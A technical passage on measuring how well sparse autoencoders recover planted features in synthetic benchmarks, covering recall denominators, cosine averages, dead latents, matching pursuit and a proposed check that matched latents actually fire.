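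In a similar test with 512 latents and seven features per sample, the weak half of the features had lower strengths instead of lower frequencies. Strong features were again easier to recover, but grouping gave no clear advantage. This is unsurprising, since the groups differ in how often their latents fire, not in how strong a signal they need.

An overall recall would have obscured these results. A dictionary that finds all the strong features and none of the weak ones has a plain recall of 50%, however rare the weak ones are. Its weighted recall is 77% when the weak features are 0.3 times as common as the strong ones and 91% when they are 0.1 times as common, even though the dictionary is no better. Reporting recall separately for each half avoids both problems. If frequencies vary continuously, recall can be reported for each quarter of the features instead.

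*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* does something close to this. It reports an average over all features and also a "Rare F1", which averages the F1 score for firing over the least frequent quarter of the planted features.

The paper also explains that rare features lag because the average training signal for a feature's decoder direction is proportional to *p*, the share of samples on which the feature is active. The same error therefore gets a smaller correction when the feature is rarer. If the frequencies of 16,384 features are inversely proportional to the square root of their rank, the slowest direction takes at least 128 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent with the activations held fixed. For Adam, the optimiser most people use, the corresponding measure of imbalance is at least 11.

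The paper's own method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to cancel this effect. On a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent per planted feature, it reached a Rare F1 of 0.28 after 1,000 updates. Two variants with ordinary gradient updates scored lower even after 100,000. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each variant had its own tuned settings. Slow learning also can't fully explain the results in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, since TopK recovered several times as many features as BatchTopK from equally uneven data.

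### Dictionaries with fewer latents than features

In SynthSAEBench, the recommended width of 4,096 latents limits even a perfect dictionary to a one-to-one recall of 25%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow dictionary because they expect any autoencoder trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

At least three denominators are defensible here. Suppose a dictionary cleanly matches 2,000 features, of which 1,800 are among the 4,096 most frequent.

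| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All planted features | 2,000/16,384 | 12% |
| The most that the width allows | 2,000/4,096 | 49% |
| The 4,096 most frequent features | 1,800/4,096 | 44% |

The 12% measures how much of the planted list the dictionary recovered, and the 49% measures how well it used its latents. The 44% rests on the assumption that a narrow dictionary should use its latents for the most common features. That is a reasonable guess about what minimises reconstruction error, but learning a rarer feature cleanly isn't a mistake.

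Averaging the best cosine over all 16,384 features can give a narrow dictionary a higher score for mixing features than for recovering some of them exactly. Suppose each of 4,096 latents is an equal mixture of four nearly perpendicular features, with no feature shared between latents. Each feature's best cosine is then about 0.5, and so is the average. A dictionary with 4,096 exact features scores 1 on those features and about 0.15 by chance on the rest, for an average of 0.36. At a cutoff of 0.9, however, recall is 25% for the exact dictionary and zero for the mixed one.

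This makes one published set of scores hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and report mean max cosine similarities of 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK at two sparsity settings, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others. TopK's scores are far above what 4,096 latents could achieve as an average over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, so either the dictionaries were wider or the average runs over latents instead of features.

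The benchmark's headline comparison also compares scores from different populations. The supervised classifiers reached an F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best autoencoders' 0.88 is an average over all their latents. Scoring the autoencoders on rarer features could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

In their main comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs at 15 to 45 active latents per sample, with five seeds per setting. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on both directions and firing, despite reconstructing the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar scores on both.

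Matching pursuit, by contrast, explained more variance than any other design, but its directions and firing were poor. It chooses latents one at a time, picking the latent that best fits the sample, subtracting that latent's contribution, and repeating the process on what remains.

To find out why, they packed the same 16,384 features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its direction and firing scores fell. They interpret this to mean that choosing latents in sequence lets the autoencoder use chance overlaps between features to rebuild a sample without learning the features that produced it.

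Later results complicate this a little. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* repeats the experiment with slightly different data, in which a child feature's strength no longer scales with its parent's. The table gives two figures, both averaged over three seeds: the mean cosine over one-to-one pairs, and how many of the 4,096 latents never activated on a million test samples.

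| Design | Cosine, 768 dimensions | Cosine, 256 dimensions | Dead latents, 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.51 | 156 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1,235 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.49 | 162 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Standard, L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 |

Matching pursuit ranks behind three of the other designs at the benchmark's usual 768 dimensions, but ahead of all of them at 256. It may well exploit overlaps between features, but its directions are not necessarily worse than other designs' when overlap is severe.

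The last column also matters for the ranking. About 30% of JumpReLU's latents were dead at 256 dimensions, and the average of 0.56 includes them. If the dead latents point in random directions, each would have a cosine of about 0.25 with its closest feature, and the live latents would average about 0.69. JumpReLU would then score about the same as matching pursuit instead of well below it.

These averages leave out the 12,288 features without a partner, so Matryoshka's 0.76 doesn't mean it found three quarters of the planted features. If the cosines of the 4,096 pairs average 0.76, at most 84% of the pairs can reach 0.9, so one-to-one recall over all 16,384 features is at most 21%.

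### Matched latents that never fire

A single autoencoder can also score well on directions and poorly on firing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, direction scores improved for every design and firing scores got worse. They attribute the worse firing scores to the difficulty of telling a weak occurrence of a feature from interference. Shi and colleagues describe another test on hierarchical data, in which the best sparsity setting for directions was not the best one for firing.

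In the extreme case, a latent can point along a planted feature but never fire for that feature alone, because its decoder direction and encoder are separate parameters. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is exactly *v*, and its encoder reads along *v* and subtracts 1.2. When *v* is active alone at its usual strength of about 1, the result is negative and the latent doesn't fire. If another feature with a strength of 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with *v* is also active, the reading before subtraction rises to 1.3, so the latent fires weakly. The latent is therefore live and has a perfect cosine with *v*, but it can't detect *v* by itself.

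In Bal's experiment, described earlier, this happened for 17 of the 22 features in the deliberately weak autoencoder, including one with a cosine of 0.92, and for 2 of the 22 in the best one. Features with a higher cosine tended to show a more specific effect when Bal intervened on the latent, but the correlation of 0.66 is too weak for cosine to replace a check.

This is one author's small toy study, and the 9% came from features stored as opposite pairs, so there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. In this study, though, requiring the matched latent to fire lowers the best autoencoder's recall from 22/22 to 20/22 and leaves the weak one with at most 5/22.

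### A minimum check on firing

Dropping dead latents is necessary but doesn't catch live latents that fire only for other features. The experimenter also has to test each match on its own feature:

1. Run the autoencoder on a large evaluation set and drop every latent that never fires. Report how many remain.
2. Find the matches at the chosen cutoff among the remaining latents.
3. For each matched feature, build samples that contain only that feature, at strengths drawn from its usual distribution. If the data have a constant offset, add it.
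4. Keep the match only if the latent fires on most of these samples. What counts as "most" should be fixed before training.
5. Recompute recall and precision, and report them next to the figures from cosines alone.

This takes very little computation, since a few hundred samples per feature are plenty, but some details can go wrong.

Rare features interfere with the first step. In the harder data of Korznikov and colleagues, about 500 of the 3,200 features would be expected to appear less than once in 65,536 samples, the size of Plascencia's evaluation set. A latent that perfectly detects the rarest feature would look dead about four times out of five. The evaluation set would need nearly a million samples to have a 95% chance of including that feature. Adding the single-feature samples from step 3 to the evaluation set would take less computation.

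For BatchTopK, step 4 should use the fixed firing threshold that the autoencoder uses after training. During training, whether a latent fires depends on the other samples in the batch, so in a batch of single-feature samples, many latents would fire that normally would not.

Hierarchical features need different test samples. In SynthSAEBench, "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog", so a sample with only the child feature is unlike anything in training, and a latent's failure to fire on it proves little. A fairer test compares samples that contain only the parent with samples that contain both. The child's latent should fire when both are present and rarely when the parent is alone.

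This test is lenient, since a match can pass even if the latent also fires for a dozen other features. The single-feature samples can reveal this with no extra work. Running every latent on every feature's samples gives a second table, the same size as the table of cosines, that records which latents fire for which features.
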